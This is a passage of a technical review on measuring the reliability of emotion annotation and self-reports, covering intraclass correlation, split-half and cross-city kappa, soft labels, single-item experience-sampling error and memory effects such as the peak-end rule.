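For ratings on a scale, researchers often report the **intraclass correlation coefficient**, or ICC, which estimates the share of variance due to true scores. If k raters each rate every clip, the calculation needs two quantities. MSR is k times the variance of the clips' average ratings. MSE is the variance that remains after removing differences between clips and differences between raters' averages. Then

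ICC for a single rater = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

ICC for the mean of k raters = (MSR − MSE) / MSR

With three raters, a true-score variance of 1 and an error variance of 1, MSR is 4 and MSE is 1. The single-rater ICC is 3 / 6, or 0.50, and the ICC for the mean is 3 / 4, or 0.75, which matches the Spearman–Brown formula. A paper that reports only "ICC = 0.75" leaves unclear whether the individual raters were fairly consistent or whether many noisy ratings were averaged. If a model trains on averaged ratings, the ICC for the mean describes the reliability of its labels, while the single-rater ICC describes how reliable one more listener's ratings would be.

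The formulas above measure consistency, so a rater who scores every clip one point too high does not lower the coefficient. A second version measures absolute agreement and counts the extra point as error. Pearson correlation and CCC differ in a similar way.

### Split-half reliability

Some labelling methods make ordinary measures of agreement misleading. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), in *Emotion Intensities in Tweets*, scored 7,097 tweets for how angry, afraid, joyful or sad the writer was. They suspected that people would be inconsistent if they scored tweets directly, so they used best–worst scaling, in which annotators saw four tweets at a time and picked the most and the least intense. Each tweet appeared in eight sets of four, and three people judged each set. A tweet's score was the percentage of times annotators picked it as most intense minus the percentage of times they picked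 it as least intense, rescaled to 0–1.

If two tweets in a set are almost equally angry, annotators will split between them. The split correctly gives the tweets similar scores, but it would lower kappa. The researchers therefore calculated split-half reliability. They randomly divided the judgements of each set into two groups, computed scores from each group and correlated the two sets of scores, repeating this 100 times. The average Pearson correlations were 0.80 for anger, 0.85 for fear, 0.88 for joy and 0.85 for sadness. Each group held only about half the judgements, so these figures understate the reliability of the final scores, which would be about 0.89 to 0.94 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

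For BRIGHTER, a collection of nearly 100,000 short texts in 28 languages, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) asked fluent speakers to rate each emotion in a text from 0 (absent) to 3 (high). To check the labels, they randomly split each text's ratings in half, derived a class from each half and counted how often the two classes matched, averaging over 1,000 repetitions. The overall result, which they call the split-half class match percentage, was above 60%. They chose this measure over an agreement coefficient because they wanted to know whether repeating the annotation would produce similar final labels. Adding raters makes the final labels more repeatable but does not change the average agreement between two raters.

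That 60% is weaker evidence than it looks because the measure doesn't correct for chance. If each half independently gave 80% of texts a 0 for fear, the halves would match on at least 64% of the texts by chance. As the paper describes it, the measure also counts scores in neighbouring bins as a match. The number of raters varies too, from two per text in Tatar to between five and thirty in English. The team translated the texts for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, from the Mozambican Portuguese set and reported the Portuguese score for both.

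### What emotion datasets report

Agreement in the best-known speech datasets is modest. *Style Amnesia* (2025) compares IEMOCAP with MELD, a dataset of dialogue from the television series *Friends*, and with CREMA-D, in which actors speak set sentences. *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026) covers the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease. In *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026), annotators classified short written descriptions of the emotions in a dialogue. *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) and *NepEMO* (2025), a study of Nepali Reddit posts, report far higher agreement.

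| Dataset | Material | Raters per item | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | Acted conversations | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.27 |
| MELD | Television dialogue | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.43 |
| CREMA-D | Acted sentences | 9.8 on average | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.42 |
| DementiaBank-Emotion | Speech of patients | 5 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.09 to 0.31, by batch |
| Emotion Transcription in Conversation | Descriptions of emotion | Not compared here | Fleiss' kappa | 0.53 |
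| Vietnamese speech | Angry, calm or panicked speech | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.86 |
| NepEMO | Reddit posts | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.88 to 0.94, by emotion |

*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) warns against comparing datasets directly by agreement scores, which measure only how consistent the raters were, so the table does not rank the datasets by quality. The Vietnamese annotators chose among three states that sound very different, while the IEMOCAP students had ten options, including "happy" and "excited", which are hard to separate, as the proposal scene shows. Agreement also varies by emotion within a dataset. In the conversation study, kappa was 0.56 for surprise and 0.23 for disgust.

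The Alzheimer's recordings show how much agreement depends on the procedure. Five annotators reached a kappa of only 0.094 on the first batch. After a workshop to settle ambiguous cases, kappa rose to 0.313 on the second batch, then fell to 0.231 on the third. Some of the disagreement arose because the annotators differed in how readily they heard emotion. Individual annotators marked between 5% and 26% of utterances as something other than neutral. Kappa would rise whether the workshop taught the annotators to hear patients' emotions better or only to handle doubtful cases in the same way.

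### The Emozionalmente study

Every clip in Emozionalmente has an intended emotion and five listener votes. Giordano and colleagues found an alpha of 0.476 across all 34,510 votes. Excluding the votes that listeners had flagged for poor audio raised alpha only to 0.501, so bad recordings explain little of the disagreement.

Individual votes matched the intended emotion 66.4% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the most common vote, because the majority often outvotes one listener's mistake. Listeners most often confused fear with sadness, joy with surprise, and disgust with sadness, and these were still the three most frequent confusions after the votes were combined. Neutral clips had the highest recognition rate, with 92% recognised as intended, compared with 67% for fear.

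The more the listeners agreed, the more often their winning label was the intended one:

| Votes for the winning emotion | Clips | Winning label matches the intended emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 1,792 | 100% |
| Four of five | 1,909 | 87.0% |
| Three of five | 2,070 | 66.3% |
| Two of five, tied with another emotion | 715 | 60.3% |
| Two of five, no tie | 416 | 48.1% |

The perfect score in the first row is a little odd. When four listeners agreed, they chose an unintended emotion 13% of the time, so one would expect a few unanimous mistakes among 1,792 clips. The way the corpus was assembled may partly explain the score.

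The researchers then trained small classifiers on top of three existing speech models to predict the listeners' winning label, and tested them on speakers absent from the training data. Accuracy was 0.923 on unanimous clips and 0.484 on ties. The low accuracy on ties reflects the labels more than the models, because nearly every tie among five votes is two against two, and the researchers broke ties by a fixed order of the categories. A model that always named one of the two leading emotions, but had to guess which one the rule favoured, would score about 0.50. Accuracy was lower, at 0.440, on clips where one emotion won with only two votes.

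The best model matched the intended emotion in 82.5% of clips, averaged over the seven emotions, and the label listeners chose most often in 74.6%. Giordano and colleagues do not conclude that intended emotions make better labels, because the two scores measure different things. They distinguish a label's reliability from its authority, meaning its standing as the right answer. A panel of listeners could agree perfectly and still be the wrong reference for a particular use.

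### The same faces in different cities

All the coefficients so far come from one group of raters. Wong and colleagues asked whether agreement would carry over to another group. They had people in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest watch short videos of faces and select every emotion they perceived from a list of 30, with an "unsure" option. The platform and instructions were the same in all three cities. They collected almost four million judgements of 38,499 videos, with at most two raters per video in each city.

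To compare two cities, the researchers calculated a kappa from pairs of labels, one from each city, and called it **cross-replication reliability**. Disagreement within each city lowers this kappa even when annotators in the two cities see emotions the same way, so the researchers also applied Spearman's correction for attenuation, using each city's own kappa as its reliability. A corrected value near 1 means that the average judgements in the two cities are nearly the same apart from noise.

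| Emotion | Cities | Kappa within each city | Kappa between cities | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Contemplation | Kuala Lumpur, Budapest | 0.75 and 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Agreement on sadness is good. For awe, the low kappa between cities is mostly noise from inconsistent ratings in both cities, and the underlying judgements are fairly similar. Contentment is more troubling, because raters within Mexico City and within Kuala Lumpur agreed with one another, but the two groups applied the word to different faces. A study run only in Kuala Lumpur would have reported "substantial" agreement on contentment without showing that the label meant something else in Mexico City.

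The corrected values need caution, as with any correction for attenuation. For shame, the kappa in Mexico City was only 0.02, and the corrected figure for Mexico City and Budapest was 2.15, which is impossible.

Inel and colleagues later analysed a fourth set of judgements, from an international pool of raters, and found an overall alpha of 0.13, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 in the three cities. They attribute the low figure to the raters' diversity. If they are right, part of the agreement in a typical dataset comes from recruiting similar people, and a more representative panel would look less reliable.

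### Agreeing on a mistake

Raters can agree without being right even if they don't share a background. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. They argue that labelling data is a form of measurement, and that agreement is evidence of its reliability but not of its validity. Annotators can all misunderstand the concept, make the same false assumption or follow a vague instruction in the same way.

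Aiming for agreement can make the labels worse. One interviewee had worked on court transcripts, marking passages that relied on gender stereotypes. Frequent interruptions made it unclear whether an exchange should count once or three times, so the team switched to longer passages, which they expected to raise agreement. A stereotype repeated three times in one exchange then counted only once, although repetition probably affects a jury. Emotion researchers face a similar choice when they decide how long a clip should be.

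Harvey and colleagues also list five sources of bad labels, which call for different remedies:

- **Error:** the annotator did not follow the instructions.
- **Ambiguity:** the instructions do not settle the case.
- **Impossibility:** the item contains too little information to settle it.
- **Subjectivity:** the answer depends on the annotator's own values, feelings or beliefs.
- **Identity:** the wrong kind of person, or a machine, did the labelling.

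A low kappa does not show why annotators disagreed. Retraining annotators helps reduce their errors, but it cannot add information to a muffled two-second clip.

One partial check on raters is to test them on a task with a known answer. In *Knowing Your Annotator*, Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) asked 20 people to track the brightness of a green screen and the pitch of a tone for a minute each, before rating how engaging 30 video game clips were. The short tests predicted with 80% accuracy who would rate the games reliably, but "reliably" meant close to the other raters in the same group. The tests can identify someone who is distracted or has no sound, but they would not detect a mistaken idea of engagement that everyone shares.

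### Disagreement as information

Other researchers argue that agreement shouldn't be the goal, because a passage can support several readings and annotators who split between them have recorded something true about it. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) makes this case with Hemingway's novella *The Old Man and the Sea*. Three research assistants read the book and labelled 1,677 short passages with up to three of eight emotions each. Alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, so by the usual thresholds the labels are too unreliable to use.

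Much of that disagreement can be explained. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), an earlier analysis of the same labels, found that two of the assistants listed the same emotion first in 42% of cases but shared at least one emotion in 62%. Certain pairs of emotions were repeatedly given as alternative readings of the same passage, which suggests that the categories overlap. The annotators also differed in which emotions they were willing to combine. The third assistant labelled only 184 passages, while the others labelled 1,593 and 1,369, so treating the blanks as judgements that a passage had no emotion would count missing data as disagreement.

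Öhman and colleagues looked for the same patterns in GoEmotions and BRIGHTER and found related ones, including raters who habitually choose more labels than others for the same comment. They caution that such patterns do not establish why any two people disagreed.

If disagreement is informative, a model should learn from all the votes. Researchers usually train on a hard label, which is the winning emotion alone. A soft label keeps the shares, such as 0.6 joy and 0.4 surprise. To score a model against soft labels, they often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model's probabilities q equal the vote shares p and grows as they move apart:

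KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

For the clip above, a model that gives joy 0.6 and surprise 0.4 has a divergence of 0, while one that gives joy 0.95 and surprise 0.05 has a divergence of 0.56. Their accuracy on the clip is the same because both give joy the highest probability.

Giordano and colleagues trained matching models on hard and soft labels from Emozionalmente. The models did about equally well at identifying the emotion with the most votes, scoring 0.731 with hard labels and 0.736 with soft labels, averaged over emotions. But their average divergence from the listeners' votes was 1.22 with hard labels and 0.51 with soft labels. On clips with tied votes, it was 2.12 with hard labels and 0.67 with soft labels.

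*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results outside emotion research, on judgements of politeness, images and whether one sentence follows from another. Soft labels reduced the divergence by 32% on average. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task, which had 100 votes per item, and did not change significantly on the others. The models' predictions were also more uncertain on the items people disagreed about.

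Part of this advantage is built in, because training on soft labels directly minimises the divergence that the researchers then report. The more persuasive finding is that the models lost no accuracy, though on the Hemingway passages, models trained on hard labels could score higher on F1. Even there, the probabilities from soft-label training fitted the spread of the annotators' judgements better.

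Five votes are also a small sample. If 60% of all listeners would hear joy in a clip and the rest surprise, a panel of five will split three to two in favour of joy only about 35% of the time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that when an image had only a few votes, training on the votes one at a time worked better than training on the share of votes each label received. With many votes per image, the two methods did equally well.

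Vote shares lose information too. Suppose ten people label two comments. For the first, five choose both fear and sadness and five choose neither. For the second, five choose only fear and five choose only sadness. Both comments get 50% fear and 50% sadness, but the annotators probably disagree about whether the first expresses any emotion and about which emotion the second expresses.

An annotator's vote may reflect a lasting personal interpretation, which is information, or a momentary slip, which is noise. Most datasets have each person label each clip once, which is not enough to tell the two apart. Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend having the same annotators label clips again, as well as comparing labels from different annotators.

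### Why self-reports have no agreement score

Every coefficient in this section requires at least two labels for the same thing from interchangeable annotators. Kappa compares two annotators and alpha compares pairs of labels within an item, so neither can be calculated when each item has only one label. The ICC requires several ratings of each clip to separate error from real differences between clips, and split-half reliability requires enough ratings to form two groups. Self-report labels meet none of these requirements because only one person had the feeling. Anyone else who labels the same moment is an observer, and a disagreement between their label and the speaker's could come from an error in either label or from a real difference between what the speaker felt and what they showed.

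It is tempting to borrow the observers' figure and suppose that if listeners agree about a set of recordings, the speakers' own labels must be about as reliable. The arithmetic does not support this. Write each listener's rating as P + e, where P is how the clip sounds to listeners on average and e is that listener's error. Write the speaker's rating as F + d, where F is the speaker's true score and d is the error in reporting it. The reliability of a single listener is

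var(P) / (var(P) + var(e))

and the reliability of the speaker's label is

var(F) / (var(F) + var(d))

The formulas for listener agreement and for the reliability of speakers' self-reports have no term in common. If speakers chose their own labels at random, listeners would agree just as well. A speaker with a flat voice may know precisely how anxious she is even if five listeners each give a different answer.

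The same gap exists when observers are asked to judge the inner state directly. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez defined their scores as the intensity of emotion the tweet's writer felt, but collected them from readers. The correlation of 0.88 for joy means that readers rank the tweets consistently. No writer supplied a rating, so it does not measure how consistently the writers would have described their own joy.

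Unlike agreement within the panel, the correlation between the speakers' ratings and the panel's average can set a minimum for the reliability of the self-reports. If the errors on the two sides are unrelated, the attenuation formula implies that this reliability is at least the squared correlation divided by the reliability of the panel's average. With a correlation of 0.50 and a panel reliability of 0.80, the minimum is 0.25 / 0.80, or 0.31. A correlation near zero gives a minimum near zero, but it does not show that the self-reports are unreliable, since the speakers may be consistently reporting feelings that they hide well.

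## Studies that ask people the same question twice

The direct way to measure random error in self-reports is to ask the same person again, but the answer may also change because the feeling has changed. Internal consistency can be measured without waiting, by comparing answers to similar questions asked together, but this requires at least two questions per scale. Like emotion corpora, many experience sampling studies ask only one, because a survey that interrupts people several times a day has to be short. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a review of experience sampling (also called ecological momentary assessment), notes that applied studies seldom report reliability.

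### Repeating one question in the same survey

*Assessing the reliability of single-item momentary affective measurements in experience sampling* (Dejonckheere, Demeyer and colleagues, 2022) proposed two ways to separate error from real change. The first is to repeat a question before the feeling has had time to change. For a week, 91 people from the general population received ten surveys a day. In each survey, they rated six positive and six negative emotions on sliders from 0 to 100, and answered one of the twelve questions, chosen at random, a second time. A participant who answered every survey produced 70 pairs of answers, about six per emotion.

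Only seconds separated the two answers in a pair. If the true score T stayed the same, it cancels when we subtract one answer from the other:

X1 − X2 = (T + E1) − (T + E2) = E1 − E2

When the two errors are unrelated and equally large on average, the mean of the squared differences is var(E1) + var(E2), or twice the error variance. Halving it gives the estimate:

var(E) = mean of (X1 − X2)² / 2

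Suppose five pairs of answers are 62 and 70, 35 and 31, 80 and 60, 48 and 60, and 15 and 11. The differences are 8, 4, 20, 12 and 4 points, and their squares average 128. The error variance is half that, 64, and its square root, the standard error of measurement, is 8 points.

The study's figure was also roughly 8 points. The figure and the method for calculating it appear in *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings in ESM / EMA*, an account of the study on the website of m-Path, a survey platform that Dejonckheere part-owns. The account describes the 8 points as the gap between two answers, but the method gives the error in one answer. The gap is larger because both answers contain error. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points, about one pair of answers in twenty would differ by more than 22 points even though the feeling had not changed.

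Ratings near either end of the scale contained less error, because a rating close to zero can't fall much lower. Negative emotions were therefore rated slightly more reliably than positive ones, since people in a community sample rarely report much anger or sadness. Participants' conscientiousness, neuroticism and wish to look good to others had little effect on the size of the error.

### Which variance the 27% refers to

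Dejonckheere and colleagues estimate that error makes up about 27% of the variance in people's answers. In their abstract, they describe this as a share of the "total variability in participants' affective responses", which could include the differences between cheerful and gloomy people. In the m-Path account, it is a share of within-person variance, the variation among one person's own answers. The two readings lead to different conclusions about how well a rating tracks someone's mood.

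If an error variance of 64 is 27% of the total, the total is about 237, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points. *Highs and lows* (Sicorello, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2020), a study of genes and reactions to daily events, offers a rough comparison. In it, 326 people rated eight positive and eight negative emotion words on scales of the same length. Within persons, scores had a standard deviation of 16.7 points for positive emotions and 9.9 for negative ones. Pooling everybody's answers raises these to about 22.7 and 13.3. Averaging the positive and negative variances gives a standard deviation of about 14 within persons and 19 for the pooled answers, so 15 fits the within-person reading better. This is only weak evidence, because the participants were different and their scores were averages over several words.

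Under the within-person interpretation, a single answer distinguishes one person's moments from each other with a reliability of 0.73. Its correlation with another measure can therefore be no higher than √0.73, or about 0.85, if the two measures' errors are unrelated.

The error in points is a better guide to other settings than the reliability of 0.73, because reliability also depends on how much the feelings vary. If someone's ratings during an eventful week have a standard deviation of 25 points and the error is still 8, reliability rises to 0.90. In a dull week with a standard deviation of 10, it falls to 0.36. Nobody knows whether the 8-point error also applies to speakers who rate a few seconds of their own speech on a five-point scale.

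### Waiting a little and extrapolating back

The second method sends another short survey soon after the first. Some of the difference between the two answers now comes from real changes in feeling, so the researchers estimate how large the differences would have been with no delay. Suppose that half the mean squared difference is 80 after five minutes, 96 after ten and 112 after fifteen. It grows by 16 every five minutes, so a straight line through the three points reaches 64 at zero minutes. That 64 is error, and the growth above it reflects changing feelings.

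Waiting before repeating the question gives people time to forget their first answer, which is an advantage over asking again at once. But the result then depends on the shape of the line fitted to the data. If feelings change quickly in the first minute and slowly afterwards, a straight line through later points gives too high a value at zero delay and counts some real change as error. Dejonckheere and colleagues applied the two methods in two studies of everyday emotion, and the figures of almost a tenth of the scale and 27% summarise both studies.

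### Other estimates of the same error

Researchers can also estimate the error without repeating a question, by using a statistical model. Tuerlinckx, Kuppens and colleagues (2025), in *New developments in Experience Sampling Methodology*, report that a model of this kind estimated error at 30–50% of the variability, in the same data where the repeated question gave 27%. That would put reliability between 0.50 and 0.70. The model's estimate is expected to be higher, because it counts feelings too brief to last until the next survey as error, while the repeated question understates the error because people remember their earlier answers. The true share probably lies between the two estimates.

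*Single-Item Reliability for Intensive Longitudinal Data*, a recent preprint, adds a separate level for days to the model, so that a day that was bad overall is no longer treated as a series of unrelated errors. Its example is a single question about negative emotion, which students answered several times a day before and after receiving their exam results.

In *Chasing consistency*, Vanhasbroeck, Vanbelle and colleagues (2023) repeated the event rather than just the question. In an online game, 1,398 people opened one of four doors, won or lost between 10 and 50 pence, and then rated how they felt. They believed the outcomes were random, but the same series of 28 wins and losses appeared five times in the same order.

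The study concludes that at least 16% of the variation was error, and puts earlier estimates from daily life at between 10% and 50%. The 16% matches its highest coefficient, 0.84, which describes how consistently the game could measure a person's sensitivity to money from a whole series of 28 ratings. For single ratings, the coefficient for telling the outcomes apart was 0.58, but this overstates the error because it counts real differences in how people react to winning as noise. The design also assumes that a win feels the same the fifth time, and boredom could easily change that.

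The game compared six rating scales, and the choice hardly affected consistency. Players were about as consistent with nine fixed steps as with a continuous line, and as consistent on one scale from negative to positive as on separate scales for positive and negative feeling, though they found the single scale easiest to use. Marking a person's previous rating on the scale may help. *For better or for worse* reports that ratings collected this way contain less measurement error. However, the mark could also make people stay close to an earlier mistake, which would raise their scores on any test of consistency. More convincingly, the ratings also related more strongly, in a few cases, to outside measures such as neuroticism.

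### One person's moments and differences between people

When a survey asks about several emotions, researchers can estimate within-person reliability by checking whether one person's answers to "happy", "proud" and "content" rise and fall together from one survey to the next. They usually report it alongside between-person reliability, which concerns people's usual moods.

The within-person figures vary a good deal. Sicorello and colleagues found 0.88 for positive emotions, as did *Cooking for others is food for the soul*, a study of home cooks. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* reports only 0.48. The between-person figures exceed 0.90 in every study in the table. The table also includes *Emotional synchrony in family networks is linked to adolescent well-being*, which followed teenagers and their parents, and *Changes in adolescents’ daily-life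 solitary experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which repeated its surveys over several periods.

| Study | Emotions | Within persons | Between persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicorello and colleagues | Positive | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| | Negative | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| *Cooking for others is food for the soul* | Positive | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| | Negative | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| *Emotional synchrony in family networks is linked to adolescent well-being* | Positive | 0.86 | 0.97 |
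| *Changes in adolescents’ daily-life solitary experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic* | Positive | 0.77–0.82 | 0.94–0.97 |
| | Negative | 0.70–0.78 | 0.91–0.97 |
| *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* | Positive | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| | Negative | 0.59 | 0.99 |

Short scales tend to be less reliable. Koval, Ogrinz and colleagues (2013), in *Affective Instability in Daily Life Is Predicted by Resting Heart Rate Variability*, found reliabilities of 0.63 for positive emotion, measured with two words, and 0.66 for negative emotion, measured with four. *Parenting stress spirals and a gendered labour division over the Christmas holidays* gives model-based reliabilities for a single question of 0.59 within persons and 0.99 between persons, though the question was about planning family tasks, not a feeling.

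Internal consistency and the repeated question measure different things, so the table's 0.88 for eight words is not directly comparable with the 0.73 for one repeated word. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 0.88 for eight words implies about 0.48 for one. Part of the difference between 0.48 and 0.73 arises because someone can feel excited without feeling proud, which internal consistency counts as noise and a repeated question does not. Tuerlinckx and colleagues cite work in which single questions captured changes in mood as well as longer scales did, and sometimes better.

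### The same ratings with four reliabilities

Suppose a group's ratings have a variance of 100 around each person's own average, of which 73 is real change and 27 is error. Differences between people's averages add another 100. Splitting the variance evenly within and between people is realistic, since slightly more than half the variance in the university study was between people.

| Purpose | Calculation | Reliability |
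|---|---|---|
| Tell one person's moments apart | 73 / 100 | 0.73 |
| Tell any rating from any other, with everyone pooled | (73 + 100) / 200 | 0.87 |
| Tell people's usual moods apart from one rating each | 100 / 200 | 0.50 |
| Tell people's usual moods apart from the average of 70 ratings each | 100 / (100 + 100/70) | 0.99 |

Nothing about the ratings changes from row to row. Pooling raises the figure from 0.73 to 0.87 because the differences between people join the signal while the error stays the same. The last row shows why between-person figures are so high. Over 70 surveys the errors and the passing moods largely cancel, leaving the person's usual level. (The calculation treats the 70 moments as independent, which slightly flatters the result.)

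For a model meant to track one person's feelings over time, the relevant reliability is 0.73, which caps the model's correlation with that person's ratings at 0.85. Testing the model on ratings pooled across people raises the cap to 0.93, but it also lets a model score well by telling speakers apart. A program that recognised each speaker and always returned that speaker's average mood would correlate with the pooled ratings at about 0.71 without detecting any change in anyone's feelings.

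The reliability of 0.73 is an average over people, and it is lower for people whose moods vary less. If the variance in someone's real moods is 20 instead of 73, and the error variance is still 27, the reliability of their ratings is 0.43. In the university study, some students' scores hardly changed from one survey to the next while others' swung widely, so a model could fail on the steady students mainly because their labels contain little real change.

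Published coefficients do not always separate differences between people from changes within each person. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*, Rohde, Homan and colleagues (2026) had 93 Swiss students rate 11 moods up to ten or more times a day. They report an internal consistency of 0.88 from all the surveys pooled, and say that this figure mixes the two kinds of variation. They also mainly interpret single answers, whereas 0.88 describes all eleven answers combined. The Spearman–Brown formula would put one answer at 0.40, although it assumes that all eleven questions measure the same thing, and "lonely" and "focused" clearly don't.

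### Retests of annotators

Observer labels are easier to retest than self-reports, because annotators can judge the same clip again a month later. A retest would help separate annotators' lasting interpretations from their one-off mistakes, which agreement scores cannot do.

Researchers in language technology almost never ask annotators the same question twice. Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), whose count Harvey and colleagues cite, searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics research, and found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported a retest. Many of those papers involve no annotation, so the share among papers that do is higher than 0.07%, but 56 is still a small number for the whole field. Researchers also have no agreed procedure for retests, including how long to wait before asking again.

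Few of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had ever measured retest consistency. One said of the idea, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Two saw advantages over other checks. One of them called it an easy way to assess an annotator's quality, and the other pointed out that annotators' understanding of a concept changes as they work through the data. A changed label may therefore be an improvement, which a retest would count as unreliability. Relabelling some early clips at the end of a project would show whether the labels shift in one direction, as learning would suggest, or in both.

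### Errors that come back the second time

Remembered answers carry part of the first error over into the second, and the size of the resulting bias is easy to work out. With a correlation of c between the errors, the mean squared difference shrinks to

2 × var(E) × (1 − c)

and the method underestimates the error variance by the factor (1 − c). A correlation of 0.30 would mean that the real share of error in Dejonckheere and colleagues' data is 39% instead of 27%, and that reliability is 0.61. A correlation of 0.46 would raise the share to 50%, the top of the range from the statistical model. Leertouwer and Schuurman point out that researchers cannot tell who remembers their answers and tries to be consistent, and that this may vary from one survey to the next.

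People who fill in twelve sliders in a row find it hard to recall any one rating. In MuSE, speakers rated only two scales after each answer, so repeating one of them immediately would mostly have tested their memory. Asking several other questions in between would help, but it would make the session longer.

Careless answering can raise or lower the estimate of measurement error. People who tap anywhere on the slider give two different answers and inflate the error, while people who drag every slider to the same place to finish quickly give two identical answers and appear perfectly precise. Sicorello and colleagues reran their analysis without participants who had returned less than a third of the surveys, contradicted themselves across similar questions or hardly varied their answers. This removed 47 of the 326 students (14%) but did not change the study's main results.

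Asking a question twice cannot detect lasting rating habits, because they cancel along with the true score when one answer is subtracted from the other. A constant shift does not affect comparisons among one person's own moments, but a distortion that depends on the situation does. Someone who plays down their anger only at work will give the same low rating twice in each survey at the office and the same accurate rating twice in each survey at home, so the difference between office and home will appear real.

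## Experiments and diary studies on remembered emotion

Repeating a question within a minute measures the random error in a momentary rating. But most self-report labels describe a feeling that has already passed, if only by a few minutes, and memory adds its own errors. A retest cannot detect a memory error that a person repeats each time. Psychologists have instead compared what people report at the time with what they report later, and have measured how quickly people answer.

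### What people draw on when they answer

Robinson and Clore (2002), in *Belief and Feeling*, argue that people draw on different sources to answer "How angry are you?", "How angry were you at yesterday's meeting?" and "How angry have you been this year?" In their **accessibility model**, people use the most relevant information they can still retrieve. For the present, that is the feeling itself. Once the feeling has gone, they rebuild it from episodic memory, which holds details of particular events, such as who said what at the meeting. A year contains too many events to go through, and most of the details have faded, so people rely on general beliefs about themselves, such as "I'm a calm person".

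Research on sex differences in reported emotion helped prompt the model. Women tend to report stronger emotions than men when they describe their emotions in general or recall past ones, but the difference is smaller when people rate what they feel now. A likely explanation is that women believe they are more emotional than men, and that this belief affects their answers only when they are not rating a current feeling.

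Robinson and Clore tested the model in three studies with 39, 55 and 53 participants, who rated their emotions over periods of different lengths while a computer timed their answers. People who search their memory for events should take longer to answer about a longer period, while people who consult a belief should take about the same time for any period. Answers got slower as the period lengthened, up to about the last few weeks. Beyond that, answering times levelled off or fell slightly, and participants judged the last few years about as fast as the last few months. Priming tests, which check whether one judgement speeds up a later one that draws on the same knowledge, also suggested that people use different sources for short and long periods.

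If quick answers about long periods come from beliefs, they should match people's opinion of themselves more closely than slow answers do. Robinson and Barrett (2009), in *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion*, asked 69 students to rate how much they generally felt each of 60 emotions, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then gave them a self-esteem questionnaire. Students with high self-esteem rated their positive emotions higher than students with low self-esteem did, by 0.76 points in each student's fastest answers and 0.54 points in the slowest. A second study, in which 37 students rated their emotions over the last couple of months or years, gave a similar result.

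In a third study, 23 students rated how they felt at that moment and 21 rated how they felt in general. Self-esteem predicted the general ratings but not the momentary ones, as the accessibility model implies. The evidence from answering speed was weaker, because the speed effect was not statistically significant in the general group and the momentary group showed an unpredicted pattern. Students also chose their own speed in all three studies, so quick and slow answers may differ in other ways.

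A larger test found no clear switch from memories to beliefs. Walentynowicz, Schneider and Stone (2018), in *The effects of time frames on self-report*, analysed online ratings by 469 American adults of six emotions, pain and stress over periods ranging from "now" to "last year", and also "in general". Response times again rose with the length of the period, but they levelled off clearly only for sadness and anger. The researchers suggest that people may try to recall particular events even when a question covers many months. The study used exact periods, such as "last 2 weeks", which may encourage people to search their memory more than the vaguer "last few weeks" of the earlier studies.

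Participants also gave higher ratings for longer periods for every state except calm, probably because a year contains worse moments than a day and those moments come to mind. Yet they rated their sadness and anger "in general" about half a point lower than over the last year. A dataset that mixed these questions would contain differences that came only from the wording.

Many systems that estimate mental health from phones and wearable devices depend on self-reports that cover long periods. Gao and colleagues cite work that tracked depression among students and used questionnaires such as the PHQ-8 as the ground truth. The PHQ-8 asks about the previous two weeks, which is close to the point where Robinson and Clore expect people to answer from beliefs about themselves rather than from memory. A student who thinks of herself as a depressed person may score higher than those two weeks justify,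 and a model trained on her answers would learn from the inflated score.

### Peaks and endings

People also give some moments of an event more weight than others when they remember it. Leertouwer, Cramer and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback*, write the remembered rating as a weighted average:

remembered rating = Σ (w × x) / Σ w

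Here x is the feeling at each moment and w is its weight in memory. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Under the **peak-end rule**, only the most intense moment and the last moment have any weight, and they are weighted equally.

Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman proposed the peak-end rule in 1993. *From Experience to Memory* describes their experiment, in which people watched short, plotless film clips and moved a slider to show how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Afterwards they rated each clip as a whole. The peak and the end of the slider record predicted the overall ratings best. According to *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, people who watched without the slider gave similar overall ratings, so using it did not seem to create the effect. The length of the delay before the overall rating also made no difference.

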